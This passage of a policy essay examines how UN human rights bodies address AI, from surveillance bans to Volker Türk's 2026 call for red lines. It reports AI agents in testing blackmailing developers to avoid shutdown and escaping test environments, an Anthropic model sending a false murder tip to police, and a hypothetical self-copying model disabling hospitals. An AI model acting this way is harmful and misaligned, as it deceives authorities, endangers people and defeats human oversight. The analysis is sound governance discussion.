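So the omission from 63/15 leaves a smaller gap in UN standards than the joint statement alone might suggest. It could still matter, because an official drafting an AI law may look only at the resolution with AI in its title.

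Several groups also want bans. *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023), an analysis by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), points out that the Council described some AI applications in resolution 53/29 as an "unacceptable risk" but did not call for a ban or a moratorium (a temporary halt). The Council did list uses that pose serious risks when safeguards are missing, including facial recognition, behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals, but it chose not to propose banning any of them.

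ARTICLE 19, which took part in the negotiations, welcomed the phrase and urged states and companies to act on it by banning technologies that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. In *UN: Human Rights Council Session 53 concludes in Geneva* (2023), it gives the example of emotion recognition, software that infers people's feelings from signs such as their faces or voices. A government that restricts a right such as privacy must normally show that the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. ARTICLE 19 argues that emotion recognition can never meet those tests.

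The General Assembly in 2024 and the Council in 2025 called on states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development* (2024), Access Now, ARTICLE 19, ECNL and other groups praised the Assembly's wording but pressed states to add bans on emotion recognition and gender detection. The general wording leaves each government to decide whether its own system complies, and few will announce that theirs cannot. Other states can check much more easily whether a government has broken a ban on a named technology.

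The same groups objected that the Assembly had separated military from civilian AI. They argued that blanket military exemptions are inconsistent with international law, and that no standard exists for telling the two apart when a system has both uses. This objection also applies to advanced AI, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair a hospital's network or attack it. The groups also asked for an AI resolution within the UN human rights system, and the Council adopted one about two and a half years later.

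ARTICLE 19's later demands include a complete ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces and a global moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology. Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Access Now titled its September 2026 event alongside the General Assembly *From surveillance to governance*, which suggests that surveillance is still central to its work on AI at the UN.

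These bans would protect people from particular uses of AI, but they would not stop a company from training a model that its own staff could not control. Some human rights organisations have taken up that problem too. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls for binding rules that make companies disclose risks before they release high-risk systems, accept independent audits and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Participants at a meeting described in Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* called for red lines and for duties on developers to keep their systems controllable. They also wanted explicit recognition that human rights law applies throughout an AI system's life, and apparently saw no conflict between these requests.

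### Türk's red lines

In his opening speech to the Council on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk said he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". He considered AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Anthropic, Meta and other companies had reported incidents involving AI agents during testing, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

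Türk wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety and security. He said the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should at least agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification and much closer cooperation on security within the industry. Raja (2026), reporting the speech for the Third World Network, also quotes Türk's complaint that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI".

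Türk did not list the red lines he had in mind when he asked governments to start work on them, but others had proposed some a year earlier. In September 2025, a group of scientists and other signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The campaign's examples included giving AI command of nuclear arsenals and using it for cyberattacks, mass surveillance or social scoring.

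The resolution that the Council adopted a month after his speech is much milder. The closest it comes to a red line is calling on states to take "appropriate" measures against negative effects. Instead of independent verification, it endorses due diligence and impact assessments, which a company can carry out on itself. The principle of meaningful human oversight is relevant to loss of control, and the Council includes freedom from violence and harm among the rights at stake. But Shany, Velez and the civil society groups comment mostly on other matters, such as accountability, the environment and who controls the technology. They give little reason to think that loss of control, safety testing or frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) were priorities for the drafters.

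This does not mean that the Council rejected Türk's proposal, because the sponsors had settled on a cautious text before he spoke. He had also addressed his demand for red lines to the countries that host AI or supply its developers, a different group from the Council's 47 members. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, had left the Council. It had also opposed Türk's new term in July, as had Russia, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*. The Council let Türk make his case, but the host countries would have to reach an agreement elsewhere.

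### Does human rights law fit the problem?

The strongest legal argument for a human rights approach comes from the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In General Comment 36 (2018), the Committee says a state's duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. A state can breach that duty even if nobody dies. The Committee also expects states to regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and foreseeable effect on lives abroad.

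If a government has good evidence that a company's model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, then on the Committee's reading it should take reasonable steps before anyone uses the model that way. If the company had published a warning, the government would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the threat.

This argument is weakest for China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so its full obligations do not bind China. The United States has ratified it but has long argued that US duties under the covenant cover only people on US territory. Governments can also dispute the general comment, because it is an interpretation.

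The other main argument rests on due diligence, which starts when a company designs a system and continues through its use. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026, Türk said human oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to supervise a system, and the power to alter or stop it (United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*). This standard is more demanding than the resolution's general wording, and it would rule out an official who only clicks "approve". But it assumes that the system will stop when told to. Safety researchers worry that a system might resist, and legal authority to stop it would not prevent that.

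Critics can answer that human rights law works best with an identifiable victim, a responsible state and a remedy after the harm. A catastrophe that has not happened yet has no identifiable victims. The Human Rights Committee faced a similar problem in *E.W. and others v. the Netherlands*, in which more than 6,000 Dutch citizens complained that the planned deployment of nuclear cruise missiles violated their right to life. In 1993 the Committee declined to consider the merits because the complainants could not show that a violation was happening or imminent.

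Courts have since become somewhat more open to claims about future harm. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that Switzerland had violated the rights of an association's members by doing too little about climate change. But it refused to treat the four individual women in the case as victims. The court could also draw on decades of climate science and on emissions targets, while a judge deciding whether a government had done enough about loss of control over AI would have much less to rely on.

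Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a Moroccan minister, told the Global Dialogue that existing rights seemed insufficient to address psychological manipulation by algorithms, because people cannot easily notice or measure its effects. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, disagreed with the broader view that existing rights are insufficient. She said that the principles were well established but that implementation and accountability were missing.

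Human rights law also sets no technical limits on what an AI system may be able to do. Türk compared AI with new medicines, which can spend 10 to 15 years in trials and review before they reach patients. The comparison supports his call for caution, but it also helps his critics, because the right to health justifies requiring drug trials without determining how many patients a trial needs. A specialised regulator decides that. Similarly, the right to life does not determine the score on a test of biological knowledge at which a company should stop training a model.

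A government can use human rights as its reason for requiring proof of safety and leave the tests to engineers. The Canadian ambassador David Lametti told the Global Dialogue about a proposed law that would require proof that a chatbot is safe before children could use it. Requiring proof in advance answers the objection that a rights-based rule can't apply until someone has been harmed, but only if another institution has the staff and legal power to judge the proof, since the Council has neither.

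### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in a March 2023 statement responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that AI was already causing real harms, which came from the people and companies deploying automated systems. They thought talk of future machine minds drew attention away from those companies and from remedies such as transparency and protection for workers. The civil society groups that wrote about the General Assembly's 2024 resolution made a related complaint about hype and "self-interested boosters".

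The concern is reasonable for the Council, which is short of meeting time and money, so a debate on extinction could easily displace one on welfare algorithms. Governments might prefer the debate on extinction, because discussing hypothetical systems doesn't embarrass those using AI on protesters today.

Safety researchers usually answer that the two concerns support each other. Independent audits, incident reports and legal duties on developers can help with both, and the 2025 letter on red lines warned of systematic human rights violations alongside engineered pandemics. There is also some direct evidence against the distraction argument. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe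 but did not reduce their concern about present harms.

That result is about public opinion, however. Unlike survey respondents, who can worry more about everything at once, diplomats have to choose what to put on an agenda. The remedies also overlap only in part. An audit for racial bias would not reveal whether a model can break out of a test environment, and the two kinds of testing need different specialists.

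Still, the argument has weakened since 2023. Companies have now reported incidents in their own tests, so some of the warning signs are present events too. Türk's speech is at least one example of raising both present and existential concerns, since he moved within a few minutes from existential risk to jobs, democracy and the environment.

### A false police tip and a larger disaster

In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic described this type of behaviour in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku models are the smaller ones in Anthropic's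 range, so "too powerful" does not seem the right description of what went wrong.

The tip probably violated nobody's rights, because the police did not act on it. If it had named a real person and detectives had believed it, that person could have faced a search or an arrest. This would have put at stake their privacy, reputation and liberty, which the covenant protects. A murder victim's family could also have suffered if the tip had diverted the investigation.

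The United States is clearly the responsible state, because it has ratified the covenant and both the company and the police force are American. Its police need proper grounds to arrest anyone, and its government should protect people from harm by companies. Anthropic would have its own responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles to prevent the harm and help put it right.

The Council could offer a wrongly arrested person very little. A special rapporteur could write to the government and to Anthropic, but a single wrongful arrest would almost certainly not qualify for the Council's complaint procedure. The United States is staying away from the Universal Periodic Review and has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. The person would have to go to an American court, and would first have to discover that an AI system had written the tip.

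After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It might have done so earlier if an impact assessment had covered testing as well as use, and someone had asked which outsiders the test could affect. That counts in favour of due diligence, although the safeguard itself was technical.

Suppose a model under test copied itself onto outside computers and shut down hospitals in several countries. The patients' rights to life and health would be at stake, and under General Comment 36 the state hosting the developer would have had a duty to act beforehand if the disaster was foreseeable. But until the hospitals shut down, no patient could have shown that she in particular was about to become a victim, so a complaint would have faced the same obstacle as the Dutch complaint about missiles.

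Afterwards, the Council could hold a special session and order an investigation, and survivors could seek compensation. In a worse case, where people had permanently lost control of AI, there might be no court or government able to provide a remedy.

For such risks, nearly all the value of the Council's work would have to come from prevention. Velez regrets that the Council has not done more to respond to early warning signs even in ordinary political crises, citing Libya and Tunisia. On AI, it could ask OHCHR for regular reports on dangerous incidents, or appoint an expert to question governments about how they supervise developers. It could also call on host states to require independent tests before a company releases a model or connects it to the internet, though those states would still have to pass the laws and pay for the testers.
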